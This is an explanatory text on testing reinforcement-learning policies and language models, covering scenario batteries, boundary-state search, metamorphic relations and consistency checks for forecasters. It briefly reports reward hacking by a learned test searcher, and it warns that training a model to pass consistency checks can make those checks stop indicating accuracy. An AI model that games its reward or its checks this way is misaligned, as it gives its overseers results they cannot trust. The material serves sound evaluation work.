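Failing to find an incorrect component that passes every check does not prove that none exists. The set of checks is sufficient only if someone has proved that no incorrect member of the class can pass, and if the tester has reason, apart from the test results, to believe that the component belongs to that class. Narrowing the class makes the proof easier but makes it harder to show that the component belongs. If the tester runs only a random sample of the checks, the proof must also establish what share of all the checks an incorrect component would fail. This share is known for the linearity test, so 50 checks can support a precise claim, whereas a thousand small Bellman residuals from an arbitrary sample of states cannot.

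## Writing test scenarios for a learned policy

For most learned policies, no one has proved that any set of checks is sufficient. Testers can still put a policy in situations where the right action is obvious and see what it does. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (Knott, Carroll et al., 2021) presents a procedure for writing such tests and applies it to a cooking game.

The game, Overcooked-AI, is a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen. One is a learned policy, and the other stands in for a person. They put three onions in a pot, let the soup cook for 20 time steps, put it in a dish and serve it. Each soup served earns both cooks 20 points, and nothing else earns any.

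The researchers first tried having people play with the policies, but people's play varied so much that a clear result would have required a huge sample. Searching for the worst possible partner doesn't work either, because a partner who permanently blocks the serving counter reduces every policy's score to zero, and that score doesn't indicate a bug in the policy.

### From a situation to a test

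The tester starts by listing the inputs that can vary. In Overcooked, these are the kitchen's state and the partner's behaviour. Knott and colleagues sort their tests by what the right action depends on. In a state test, the right action is the same for any partner. In a partner test, it depends on the partner, but the current situation contains all the information needed to choose it. In a memory test, it depends on what kind of partner the policy has, which can be inferred only from the partner's earlier behaviour.

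The next step is to describe situations in words. For example, a finished soup might be on the counter, or the policy might be holding something useless. The partner might be an expert or a beginner, or might have stopped playing for a while.

The tester then turns each description into one or two concrete positions where a person with time to think would find the right action obvious. Each test consists of a position, the correct behaviour and a time limit.

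In ordinary software, one or two tests per situation are usually enough. A learned policy may behave differently when an irrelevant detail changes, so each test needs several versions, with the cooks and the objects on the counters in slightly different places.

Finally, the tester watches trained policies play and joins in, steering the game into odd positions and behaving as people rarely would. Failures seen this way suggest new situations, which go through the same steps. The resulting battery contains ten kinds of test:

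| Category | Situation | Behaviour that passes |
|---|---|---|
| State | A finished soup is on the counter | Picks it up and serves it |
| State | A dish or onion that the policy needs is on the counter | Picks it up |
| State | The policy is holding the wrong object | Puts it on the counter |
| State | The policy starts in an unlikely place | Plays normally |
| State | The counters hold an unusual number of objects | Plays normally |
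| Partner | The partner blocks the dispenser of an object the policy needs | Takes the object from a counter |
| Partner | Both hold the same object, and the partner is closer to using it | Puts its own object down |
| Partner | The policy is in the partner's way | Moves aside |
| Memory | The partner stands still | Takes over the partner's tasks |
| Memory | The partner moves at random | Takes over the partner's tasks |

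"Plays normally" is too vague to test, so the concrete versions check for a specific action. In one state test, a pot needs an onion, the partner is holding a dish, and the policy is in the best position to fetch the onion. The policy passes if it puts an onion in the pot in time. This is the right action with any sensible partner who is holding a dish, so the partner's habits don't matter.

In one partner test, the partner is carrying a soup and heads for the serving counter whatever happens. The policy is standing in the way and has to move. A policy that has only played with partners who give way might never have learned to do this.

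In a memory test, a soup is ready but the partner has stopped moving, as if the player had left the keyboard. The policy should collect and serve the soup. At any single moment, an absent partner looks the same as one who is about to move, so only the preceding steps show that the partner won't serve it.

### Checking the tests themselves

Before using the battery on learned policies, Knott and colleagues ran it on a program they expected to do well. This program lists the tasks to be done, plans who should do which, and moves accordingly. At its most capable settings, it passed 86% of the state tests, 95% of the partner tests and 75% of the memory tests. If a competent planner had failed most of the tests, the tests would probably have been wrong. Each remaining failure could be either a mistake by the planner or a false alarm, and the scores don't show which.

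The planner's 75% is more of a problem, because the planner has no memory, apart from a rule that makes it move at random when it has been stuck for a while, and the researchers had not expected it to do well on these tests. Its score suggests that a policy can often pass them by doing whatever task is most urgent, without working out what the partner is like. A pass is therefore weak evidence that a policy remembers anything. Testers can check their own batteries in the same way, by including a component known to lack the ability being tested and changing any test that it passes.

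*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) addresses this problem through environment design. It uses Overcooked kitchens where the best policy depends on hidden characteristics of the partner, so a policy can do better by inferring them.

### Higher test scores without higher reward

Knott and colleagues developed their procedure on existing kitchens and then designed four new ones, in case it had become too closely fitted to the old ones. One has a corridor that only one cook can pass through at a time, and another is a large open room. They trained each type of policy five times with different random seeds and estimated its success rate on the tests from 50 episodes, few enough that chance could affect close comparisons. They also measured average reward with 20 partners not used in training. Ten were networks that imitated recorded human players,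 and ten were versions of the planner with human-like flaws, such as pausing to think.

No trained policy scored above 65%, but these were small networks trained in 2021, so the figure is weak evidence of what current methods could achieve. The comparison between test scores and reward is more useful.

One of the training methods addressed a suspected cause of the failures: once a policy finds a routine that earns reward, it rarely visits other states and so gets little practice in them. The method started training episodes from states in recorded games between two people. These varied starts raised test scores in nearly every combination of test category and training partner. Average reward stayed about the same with imitation networks as training partners and fell with planners, so a developer who looked only at reward would have seen no reason to keep the change.

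In one kitchen, though, varied starts lowered the partner-test score of policies trained with a planner. Both the tests and the new training method put the policy in the middle of a game, so some of the improvement may come from training conditions that resembled the tests. Knott and colleagues also warn that games between two people might not contain the states that arise when a person plays with a policy.

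The gap between the two measures was even wider for the training partners. The best imitation networks passed 21% of the state tests and had an average reward of 71.8, while the planners with settings fitted to human play passed 81% and had an average reward of 77.7.

Average reward also depends on the partners used to measure it. Policies trained with a mixture of imitation networks and planners earned more reward than policies trained only with imitation networks, but the two groups did about equally well on the tests. The first group probably earned more because reward was measured with the same kind of mixture. The whole gain came from the kitchen with the narrow corridor.

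This evidence shows that the battery measures something average reward misses. Knott and colleagues did not compare the test scores with results from human players, so the evidence doesn't show whether the battery predicts how well a policy would work with real people.

### Situations with more than one right action

In the onion test, if the partner is holding nothing, the right move can be to fetch either an onion or a dish, depending on how the partner likes to play. Knott and colleagues discarded such situations, which they found to be relatively rare.

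A tester can choose positions where only one action makes sense, but in actual play two cooks often have to settle who does what. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) notes that many joint plans in Overcooked earn similar returns, which makes coordination sensitive to conventions. The battery leaves this kind of coordination largely untested, although it is a central part of working with someone. It also contains only decisions that a person finds obvious, so even a perfect score would be little evidence of how a policy handles difficult ones.

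Knott and colleagues suggest accepting any of several reasonable behaviours. This makes a test less likely to fail a good policy but more likely to pass a bad one. For example, if both cooks fetch an onion, each has acted reasonably, but nobody has fetched a dish. A policy could also keep switching between the onion and the dish, like the policy that went back and forth next to the goal. A test catches both faults if it requires a finished result within the time limit, such as a full pot with a dish ready beside it.

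Another option is to fix the partner's convention so that the right action is clear. If the partner always fetches dishes, the policy should fetch onions once it has had time to notice. One ambiguous situation then becomes several memory tests, one for each convention. These tests don't cover a partner who adapts to the policy at the same time.

### Later ways of varying the partner

Later studies vary the partner more systematically. *Partner Capability Estimation* describes a partner by ten abilities and removes some of them. One type of partner can't pick up vegetables, another can't cut food or deliver dishes, and a third can't handle plates or deliver dishes. The tester can use the list of abilities as a checklist, and a missing ability often makes the right action obvious because somebody else has to do that job.

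*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) adds increasing amounts of noise to the partner's behaviour and measures the share of the original reward that remains. This produces a curve rather than a single pass-or-fail result, and the tester doesn't have to decide what the right action is. The share can mislead when the original reward is low, since a policy that earns almost nothing with a good partner may keep all of that reward with a bad one. A drop in reward may also be unavoidable, because a noisier partner limits what any policy can achieve.

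The same approach works for language models. *Collab-Overcooked* (2025) checks separately whether a model asks for help correctly and whether its partner responds correctly. In one case, a cook needs a bell pepper but can't reach the dispenser, so it has to ask the other cook to take one out and put it on the counter. If the cooks never finish the dish, the two checks show whether the request or the response went wrong.

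### Finding test states at the edge of failure

People can only write tests for situations they have imagined or seen. If the policy runs in a simulator, a program can search for test states instead. But nobody has confirmed that a good action exists in each of those states, so the search needs another way to exclude failures that no policy could have avoided.

One way to write test scenarios is to solve the task first. Tappler, Cano Córdoba and colleagues (2022) did this in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* for policies that play the video game Super Mario Bros. Their program uses depth-first search. It keeps taking actions until Mario dies, then backs up to the last position with an untried action, and it stops when it reaches the end of the level. The actions that got it there form a reference solution, which doesn't have to be a good one.

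The places where the search had to back up are also useful for writing tests. Tappler and colleagues define a boundary state as one where failure is not yet certain but some action can make it certain. An example would be the last point from which Mario can still jump over a pit. Each test replays the reference solution up to a boundary state and then lets the policy play the next 40 steps. The test fails if Mario dies.

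The simulator has to let the search return to earlier positions and report when Mario dies or finishes. The search doesn't need the simulator's rules. If the game is partly random, the search must repeat each action often enough for its possible results to occur. If a result has a probability of 10%, 22 repetitions give about a 90% chance that it occurs at least once. The search took a few minutes on a laptop, while training the policies took days on a cluster.

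The tested policies had different sets of available moves. The safest one could only run and jump to the right, and it failed about 10% of the tests. A policy with more moves failed about 38%. The results also showed where each policy was weak. A version of the second policy trained with sparser rewards was safe at one boundary state where the original died, but it did worse at most other boundary states.

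Failures in these tests were avoidable because the reference solution continues from the same state to the end of the level. Every policy could make the two moves that the search used, so any of them could have followed that solution. This argument is weaker in a random environment, where the reference solution may have succeeded by luck.

The argument also fails for some of the extra tests. To cover more situations, Tappler and colleagues went back one or more steps from each boundary state and tried every combination of moves before handing over to the policy. These moves can leave the reference solution and put Mario in a position he cannot survive. They discard tests in which Mario consistently dies before the handover, but he can also be alive at the handover and already certain to die. Before counting such a failure as a bug, a tester should rerun the search from the new state. Comparing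 the policy's results on that state and on an easier version of it can also settle some cases.

A policy can also pass a safety test by doing nothing useful. Mario survives, for example, if the policy retreats from the pit and waits for 40 steps. Among the policies with little training, the safest earned the least reward. Tappler and colleagues therefore added tests of performance. They altered the reference solution at random over 50 generations, favouring versions that earned more reward and reached new states. They then started the policy from points along these versions and compared its average reward with what the versions earned. When the policy earns clearly less from the same state, the recorded actions show that a better result was possible.

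*Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) searches for pairs of nearly identical states where a driving model succeeds in one and fails in the other. Success in the neighbouring state suggests that the failure was avoidable but doesn't prove it, since a small difference in speed or position may make a crash inevitable. The results also vary between runs because the two states are so close. The method therefore reruns each pair three times when it finds it and ten times at the end, and reports how often the difference reappears.

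### Searching for varied faults

A search that maximises the number of failures may find the same crash thousands of times. In *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) looked for failures that arise in different ways. They described each run by two numbers, such as a spacecraft's horizontal position and vertical speed when it first touches the ground while landing on a pad. These place the run in one cell of a 50-by-50 grid, and each cell keeps the starting situation in which the policy earned the least reward. The search makes small changes to the stored situations, runs the policy again and updates the grid.

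With 5,000 runs per search, this method found about 30% more faults than random testing in a walking robot and up to 206% more in the spacecraft. It also found failures in 189% more cells for the spacecraft, but the other two tasks showed no significant difference in the number of such cells. Failures in different cells can still share a cause. The researchers suspect that the spacecraft often touched down in different places and then hit the same edge of the landscape.

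The simulator only has to accept a chosen starting situation and a fixed random seed. Fixing the seed makes each run repeatable, but it misses faults that appear only under other seeds.

How well this method excludes unavoidable failures depends on the task. For the walking robot, the obstacles are far enough apart for an ideal policy to pass them all. For the taxi, a policy can always avoid failure, which means driving into a wall or taking an illegal action, such as dropping off a passenger when the taxi is empty. For the spacecraft, each test applies a different initial force, and Mazouni and colleagues give no argument that a safe landing is always possible, so some of the crashes they counted may not be bugs.

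Running the simulator is often the slowest part of testing. In *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, Biagiola and Tonella (2023) run it less by using records already produced while training the policy. They use these records to train a classifier that predicts from a starting situation whether the policy will fail, then search for situations with a high predicted chance of failure and run only those. The classifier was poor on a parking task, where only 24% of the failures it predicted were real and it caught only 17% of the real ones. But the search only needs a rough guide to where failures are likely, and across three tasks it found 50% more failures than picking the most promising of many random situations.

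Biagiola and Tonella rely on rules about how the task can start to keep it solvable. In the parking task, the rules remove the obvious impossible cases by requiring that the target space be empty and that the car start far enough from parked cars to manoeuvre. For a humanoid robot, the rule only limits how far each joint's position and speed may differ from a standard starting pose, which makes it likely that the robot can recover but doesn't prove it.

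Training records also go out of date, because an earlier version of the policy produced them. In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reran 4,547 parking situations with the finished policy. It passed 71 that were recorded as failures and failed 20 that were recorded as passes, so the failure rate fell from 2.6% to 1.4%. Searches that start from recorded failures can also return them unchanged. In one driving experiment, an average of 36.8 of 50 proposed tests ended in failure, but 33.0 of these were exact copies from the records, leaving only 3.8 new failures. Simply ranking a fresh pool of 3,000 situations found 12.2 new failures.

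Xu and colleagues therefore count only new failures, and they group failures by how the run unfolded so that a tiny change to a known failure doesn't count as new. Their method predicts the whole run step by step before deciding which situations to simulate. With 50 simulator runs, it found an average of 14.5 new failures in the parking task, compared with 11.2 for the best competing combination and fewer than one for random testing.

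Testers without training records can start from what makes the task hard. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) lists such factors for common simulated tasks, including higher initial speed for a spacecraft, larger obstacles for a walking robot and more traffic for a car. The paper's method tries the hardest settings first and otherwise spreads its tests evenly, because a policy can succeed at a hard task and fail at an easier one. It took less than half the testing effort of random testing. But the hardest settings are also the most likely to be impossible, so a tester who starts with them should check that each one has a solution. In one of the listed tasks, crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole, adding holes can eventually block every route.

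A learned searcher needs checking as well. *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (2023) trained searchers with reinforcement learning to find collisions involving a mobile robot. The better of its two versions found more collisions than random sampling in 24 of 27 configurations. The paper also warns that reward hacking, in which a learner collects reward without doing what its designer intended, can severely limit the search. If a learned searcher finds few failures, the reason may be a problem with the searcher.

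### Testing with a complete model of the environment

If the tester knows every state and transition probability, a program can calculate which failures are avoidable. In *Test Where Decisions Matter*, Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024) compute the highest and lowest probability of staying safe from each state, over all possible policies. They rank the states by how much one decision can change the highest achievable probability of staying safe. Suppose braking leaves up to a 99% chance of staying safe and accelerating leaves at most 40%. The difference is 59 percentage points, so this state ranks above one where every action leaves up to 99%.

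The program looks up what the policy does in the top-ranked states, removes the other actions in those states from the model and recomputes both probabilities. As it repeats this, the two probabilities move closer together. If the lower one for some state reaches the required level of safety, the program has proved the policy safe from that state. This holds even if the program has never looked up many of the policy's other decisions, because the proof assumes the worst about them.

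The highest probabilities from the first round, before any actions are removed, show what the best policy could achieve. If they meet the required level but the tested policy falls short, the failure was avoidable.

The method requires a finite model small enough to compute with, and a policy that always chooses the same action in the same state. Its proof of safety applies to the real environment only as far as the model matches it. For larger problems, Pranger and colleagues group similar states, test a fraction of each group and mark the whole group safe if those tests pass. This requires fewer tests but can miss unsafe decisions in the untested states, so a pass is then evidence of safety rather than proof.

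## Testing a policy when nobody knows the best action

A reference solution or a complete model of the environment can show that a failure was avoidable, but testers often have neither. They can still run the policy in two related situations and check whether the results are consistent. The rule for comparing the results is called a metamorphic relation, and the tests that swap one place name for another use one.

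Gross and colleagues define such a relation by two conditions, $r_{\text{in}}$ on a pair of inputs and $r_{\text{out}}$ on the corresponding outputs. A correct program $P$ must satisfy, for all inputs $x$ and $y$,

$$r_{\text{in}}(x,y) \;\Rightarrow\; r_{\text{out}}(P(x),P(y)).$$

If two inputs satisfy $r_{\text{in}}$ but their outputs violate $r_{\text{out}}$, the program is wrong on at least one of them, though the tester may not know which. Outputs that satisfy $r_{\text{out}}$ can still be wrong, as with the classifier that answers "neutral" to everything.

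Earlier tests of driving systems used relations between single actions, such as a rule that the car should slow down by 25% in rain. To write such a rule, the tester has to know how the right action differs between the two situations, which in most tasks is nearly as hard as knowing the right actions.

### Comparing a state with an easier one

*Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022) compares the outcomes of whole runs instead. The tester only has to know that one state is no harder than another. A run succeeds if it avoids a specified failure, such as a crash. A state $t$ relaxes a state $s$ if, for every policy $\pi$, there is a policy $\pi'$ that succeeds from $t$ under all the random events for which $\pi$ succeeds from $s$.

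One of their examples is a car on a two-lane highway. State $s$ has several other cars ahead, and $t$ is the same state with one of them removed. A driver who could get through $s$ can get through $t$ by making the same decisions. If the tested policy gets through $s$ but crashes in $t$, the crash was avoidable, so $t$ is a bug (a state where another policy would do better).

The proof also covers policies that fail only some of the time. Let $F^{\pi}(s)$ be the probability that the policy fails from $s$, and let $F^{*}(s)$ be the lowest failure probability that any policy can achieve. Because $t$ relaxes $s$, $F^{*}(t) \le F^{*}(s)$. If the policy fails more often from $t$ than from $s$, then

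$$F^{*}(t) \;\le\; F^{*}(s) \;\le\; F^{\pi}(s) \;<\; F^{\pi}(t),$$

so some policy fails less often from $t$ than the tested one does. The tester never has to compute $F^{*}$.

The highway argument works because the other cars in this simulation keep to their lanes and drive at constant speed. If they reacted to each other, removing one might let the car behind it speed up and close a gap that the policy's car needed. State $t$ could then be harder than $s$, and a crash in $t$ would not prove that the policy was at fault.

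Similar relaxations exist for many tasks. A tester can remove obstacles, add fuel or postpone a deadline without knowing how to solve the task.

Small changes work best, because the check finds a bug only if the policy succeeds in the harder state and fails in the easier one. A policy that handles a busy road will probably still succeed if the tester removes nearly all the traffic, and one that crashes on a quiet road will probably crash again if the tester adds a dozen cars. Eniser and colleagues therefore make one change at a time, such as adding or removing a single car.

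The program starts from a state where the policy fails and runs the policy on up to 500 slightly harder versions of that state. If the policy succeeds in any of them, the original failure counts as a bug. An extended version also starts from states where the policy succeeds, tries easier versions, and reports any in which the policy fails.

### Bugs under one random seed

In a partly random environment, estimating a failure probability takes many runs. Fixing the random seed is much faster because each state then needs only one run, but it slightly changes what the result means. Eniser and colleagues call a failed run a seed-bug if some other policy would have succeeded with the same seed.

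A seed-bug can occur in a state that is not a bug. Suppose staying in the right lane carries a 5% risk of a crash and moving to the left lane carries a 1% risk. The policy moves left, but under this seed another car enters the left lane and they collide. Staying right would have avoided the crash, so the run is a seed-bug, even though moving left was the better choice. A bug can also fail to show up as a seed-bug, because a policy that takes needless risks will still succeed under most seeds. In a deterministic environment, the two definitions are equivalent.

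Most seed-bugs in the experiments were also bugs. In a game about landing a spacecraft, the figure was 98%.

The proof behind the slower check assumes exact failure probabilities, but Eniser and colleagues estimate each one from 50 runs. If a policy fails 10% of the time in both states, the harder state will show fewer failures than the easier one in about four comparisons out of ten, just by chance. With up to 500 harder states to compare, at least one is almost certain to look better. A tester can guard against this by rerunning the flagged pair with new seeds before counting it as a bug.

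Fixed seeds also make tests easy to store. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a test case as a state and a key that determines all the simulator's randomness. The paper makes random policies deterministic by always taking their most likely action, so a policy that picks actions randomly when deployed may behave differently from the version tested.

### What the comparison found in three games

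Eniser and colleagues tested well-trained policies in three games. They made states easier by removing a car ahead in the highway game, lowering the ground to give the spacecraft more time to land, and smoothing the terrain for a two-legged walking robot. They ran the tests eight times on each game, for 24 hours each. The fixed-seed check found an average of 71.2 seed-bugs per run in the highway game, 59.1 for the spacecraft and 13.3 for the walking robot.

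The highway game is small enough to compute the right verdict for every test state. There were 79.8 seed-bugs on average, and the fixed-seed check found 89% of them. The slower check, based on failure probabilities, reported 553.2 bugs, and the true total was 588.7. The totals differ so much because the fixed-seed check skips every state where the policy happens to succeed under the chosen seed, and because the slower check also counts states where the policy fails only slightly more often than necessary.

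For the spacecraft, at least half of the failures were unavoidable. The number of bugs found also depended on how varied the test states were. The program kept a new test state only if it differed enough from those already stored. Without this filter, seed-bugs for the spacecraft rose from 59.1 to 336.2.

The evidence is strongest for the highway game, where the relaxation follows from the rules of the simulation. The assumption that lower ground or smoother terrain never makes the task harder is plausible, but it rests on the tester's judgement.

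### Measuring how much easier a state is

A relaxation only tells the tester that one state is no harder than another. If the tester knows how much easier it is, the same two runs can reveal more bugs. Eisenhut and colleagues use a dominance function for this, and compute it automatically for planning problems. The function assigns each pair of states a number $D(s,t)$ that satisfies

$$D(s,t) \;\le\; h^{*}(s) - h^{*}(t),$$

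where $h^{*}$ is again the cost of the cheapest plan. If $D(s,t) = 2$, reaching the goal from $t$ is cheaper than from $s$ by at least 2.

For example, suppose a truck has to deliver several parcels, and the best plan is the one with the fewest actions. In state $s$, one parcel is waiting at the depot. State $t$ is identical except that this parcel is already at its destination. Any plan for $s$ must load and unload the parcel at least once. Leaving out those actions gives a plan that works for $t$, so the best plan for $t$ is at least two actions shorter than the best plan for $s$.

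Now suppose the policy scores 10 from $s$ and 9 from $t$, where lower is better. Its run from $s$ shows that a score of 8 or less is possible from $t$, so $t$ is a bug and the policy's regret there is at least 1. A plain relaxation check would have missed this because the policy did better on the easier state, though not by enough.

In general, if the policy reaches the goal from $s$ at cost $c^{\pi}(s)$, then

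$$h^{*}(t) \;\le\; h^{*}(s) - D(s,t) \;\le\; c^{\pi}(s) - D(s,t),$$

and $t$ is a bug whenever $c^{\pi}(t)$ is larger than the right-hand side.

The inequality also works when $D(s,t)$ is negative, which means $t$ may be harder than $s$, but only by a limited amount. Suppose $s$ is $t$ with an obstacle removed, and going round the obstacle adds at most 2 to the cost of a plan. Then $D(s,t) = -2$. If the policy's plan has cost 10 from $s$ and 13 from $t$, $t$ is a bug because there is a plan from $t$ with cost at most 12.

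Eisenhut and colleagues compute the function once per problem, before testing starts. They split the variables that describe a state into groups, find a bound for each group and add up the bounds. This requires a formal description of every action and its effects, so a simulator alone is not enough. For some pairs of states, the method finds no bound and the comparison is inconclusive.

They built two kinds of oracle from this. One changes a single variable of the test state to produce up to ten related states, and runs the policy on each. The other stores the lowest known cost for every state it has seen. When it finds a lower-cost plan for one state, it uses the dominance function to lower the stored costs of related states, which can reveal bugs in states tested earlier. This oracle can also add a short search for lower-cost plans.

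The alternative is to search for a better plan directly. Eisenhut and colleagues compared their oracles with several such search methods on nine planning domains. One of the strongest tries to improve the policy's own plan, or searches for one from scratch if the policy found none. The table gives the percentage of test states that each oracle identified as bugs in four of the domains. A higher percentage is better because all the oracles report only real bugs.

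| Domain | Ten changed states | Stored costs, no search | Stored costs, short search | Plan improvement | Stored costs and plan improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 11.0% | 32.9% | 84.0% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Satellite | 42.7% | 52.7% | 53.1% | 54.5% | 58.1% |
| Storage | 10.8% | 3.8% | 25.5% | 32.6% | 32.6% |
| Transport | 25.0% | 27.5% | 29.3% | 35.3% | 35.4% |

Comparing ten changed states usually found the fewest bugs. The researchers stopped at ten because the tested policies were slow to run, and they expect this oracle to do better with faster policies. Combining stored costs with plan improvement was the most reliable choice. In five of the nine domains, the combination found more bugs than either part alone, because each lower-cost plan the search found also reduced the stored costs of other states.

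The oracles with stored costs were generally faster than the searches. In some domains, a search method eventually found more bugs, but took over half an hour to catch up. A developer who wants to find many bugs quickly can therefore start with the stored-cost oracles and add the search later.

### Checking systems that outperform their testers

Metamorphic relations are also useful when a system is better at its task than the people testing it. A tester who can't say how good a chess position is still knows that the same position with the colours swapped is equally good. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applies this idea to chess, legal decisions and forecasting, using metamorphic relations that may involve more than two inputs.

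The chess engine Leela Chess Zero plays far better than any human. It rates each position between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win). Fluri and colleagues changed positions in four ways that should leave the rating almost the same.

| Change | Why the rating should stay the same | Differs by more than 0.05 | Differs by more than 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or mirror a board without pawns or castling | Direction doesn't matter | 20.2% | 0.6% |
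| Play the move that the engine recommends | The rating already assumes best play | 19.5% | 0.2% |
| Play the only legal move | The player has no choice | 6.3% | 0.05% |
| Swap the two players' positions | Only the colours change | 0.4% | 0.01% |

Rotations produced the most failures, partly because each position was compared with seven others and only the largest difference counted. The positions were also artificial, with few pieces, and rarely occur in high-level play. But one failure came from a real master-level game, in which the engine recommended a blunder. After that move, the engine's estimate of Black's chance of winning fell from 68% to 0%.

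Searching eight times as many positions per rating reduced the number of failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A genetic algorithm that searched for inconsistent positions found up to nine times as many large differences as random sampling. A low failure rate on random positions therefore gives little assurance against someone who is looking for positions that cause failures.

The legal tests used court cases and criminal records. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then made some of the records better and others worse. In 78 cases (5%), the model denied bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. Even someone without legal expertise can tell that at least one of the two decisions must be wrong.

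Another model predicted whether a case involved a human rights violation. Rewording a randomly chosen fact changed the model's decision only when the model had been close to undecided. When Fluri and colleagues reworded the fact the model weighted most heavily, half of its "no violation" decisions changed, compared with 7% of its "violation" decisions. As in chess, the measured failure rate depended heavily on how the tester chose the inputs.

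### Consistent forecasts and accurate forecasts

Forecasts are hard to test because the right answers don't exist yet. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 about events years ahead and scored the inconsistency of each set of answers from 0 to 1. The table gives the share of sets that scored above 0.2.

| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite have probabilities that add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
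| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities such as world records move in only one direction over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| $P(A \mid B)\,P(B) = P(B \mid A)\,P(A)$ | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The last row looks worst partly because of how the researchers measured it. They took the square root of the difference between the two products, so a difference of only 0.04 reaches 0.2. The percentages are therefore more useful for comparing the models within a row than for comparing rows.

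Some inconsistency comes from randomness, since a model can give different answers to the same question. Fluri and colleagues measured this by asking identical questions four times. Randomness accounted for less than 20% of the large violations in the rewording test.

They also tried to make GPT-4 more consistent by telling it to write out the opposite question and answer both together. This cut its failures on opposite questions from 10.9% to 2.9%, but did not make it more consistent in general. Its failures on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and it did not improve significantly on the fourth rule.

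Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the method to ten checks and gave them a common scale. They treat the forecasts as prices and calculate how much a trader could be certain to win by betting against them. If a model gives an event probability $p$ and its opposite probability $q$, the guaranteed profit is

$$-2\log\big(\sqrt{p(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)q}\,\big).$$

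This is zero if $p + q = 1$. For $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.6$ it is about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues chose as the threshold for a failure. For $p = 0.89$ and $q = 0.01$ it is about 0.06, although both sums differ from 1 by 0.1. The measure gives more weight to errors near 0 and 1, because confusing a 1% risk with an 11% risk matters more than confusing 40% with 50%.

By this standard, o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed 58% of the checks on opposite questions taken from forecasting platforms and 56% of those on reworded questions. These rates describe models of that time. The study also examined whether consistent forecasters are accurate.

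Paleka and colleagues used questions whose answers had since become known and measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened. Models that did better on a check of conditional probabilities were also more accurate, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.71 on two sets of questions. For a check of opposite questions, the correlation was 0.60 on one set and −0.36 on the other. They tested only a few forecasters, and stronger models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which explains part of the correlation.

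Adjusting a model's forecasts to satisfy particular checks made them more consistent on those checks, but not reliably on others. It also did not reliably make them more accurate. If a developer trains a model to pass the checks, its results on them may therefore no longer indicate how accurate it is.

A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the checks on opposite and reworded questions, but it fails the conditional check, which requires $P(A)\,P(B \mid A) = P(A \text{ and } B)$, because $0.5 \times 0.5$ is not 0.5. Adding checks of different kinds therefore rules out more bad forecasters. But no number of such checks rules out a forecaster that is sure of one detailed, false story about the future. It answers 1 to everything that happens in the story and 0 to everything else, so its answers never contradict each other.

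### False alarms from approximate relations

A violation proves an error only if the relation holds exactly. Many useful relations have exceptions, or hold only within some tolerance.

*Bug or not Bug?* (Duque-Torres, Pfahl and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a calculator. Multiplying two non-negative numbers by a constant greater than 1 should increase their sum, and in the paper's tests it did so 99% of the time. The exception is $0 + 0$, where the sum correctly stays at 0, so the violation is a flaw in the relation and not a bug in the calculator. The paper's method records the inputs that violate each relation and uses a rule-mining algorithm to find what they have in common, so that a tester can restrict the relation to inputs where it should hold.

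This needs care because a real fault can also follow a pattern. If a driving policy always fails in fog, the algorithm may suggest fog as an exception to the relation. A tester should accept an exception only for a reason that doesn't depend on the component's behaviour, such as the fact that zero times anything is zero.

Test results can depend heavily on the test conditions. An earlier study reported many cases in which Stockfish, another very strong chess engine, rated equivalent positions differently. Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, repeated the study with deeper searches and more realistic positions and found far fewer differences. *A Geometric Stability Analysis of Large Language Models in Chess Evaluation* (2025) notes that the original study searched only 10 plies deep (a ply is one move by one player). For each position,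 the differences disappeared beyond a certain depth.

Martin and colleagues concluded that the technique is not yet effective for finding faults in Stockfish. Fluri and colleagues found violations in both engines, but the results are compatible because the two studies used different standards for what a violation must show. A rating from a limited search is an estimate. If equivalent positions get different ratings, at least one rating is inaccurate, but the program doesn't necessarily contain a bug. Testers should decide in advance whether they are looking for inaccurate ratings or bugs, and should run the engine at the depth its users will.

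For robots, exact agreement is too much to ask. Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots*, tested models that control a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. Three of their relations require the arm's path to stay nearly the same if the tester replaces "pick" with "grab", adds an object far from the target or slightly changes the lighting. Two require it to change. If the instruction becomes "Don't pick the apple", the path should differ by at least a minimum amount. If the apple moves by a distance $\lVert\Delta p\rVert$, the difference $d$ between the two paths should satisfy

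$$\alpha \lVert\Delta p\rVert \;\le\; d \;\le\; \beta \lVert\Delta p\rVert,$$

where the tester chooses $\alpha$ and $\beta$. A smaller change suggests that the robot hasn't noticed the move, and a larger one suggests that it is overreacting.

Using both kinds of relation prevents a policy from passing by doing nothing. An arm that never moves satisfies all three relations that require the same path but fails the two that require a different path.

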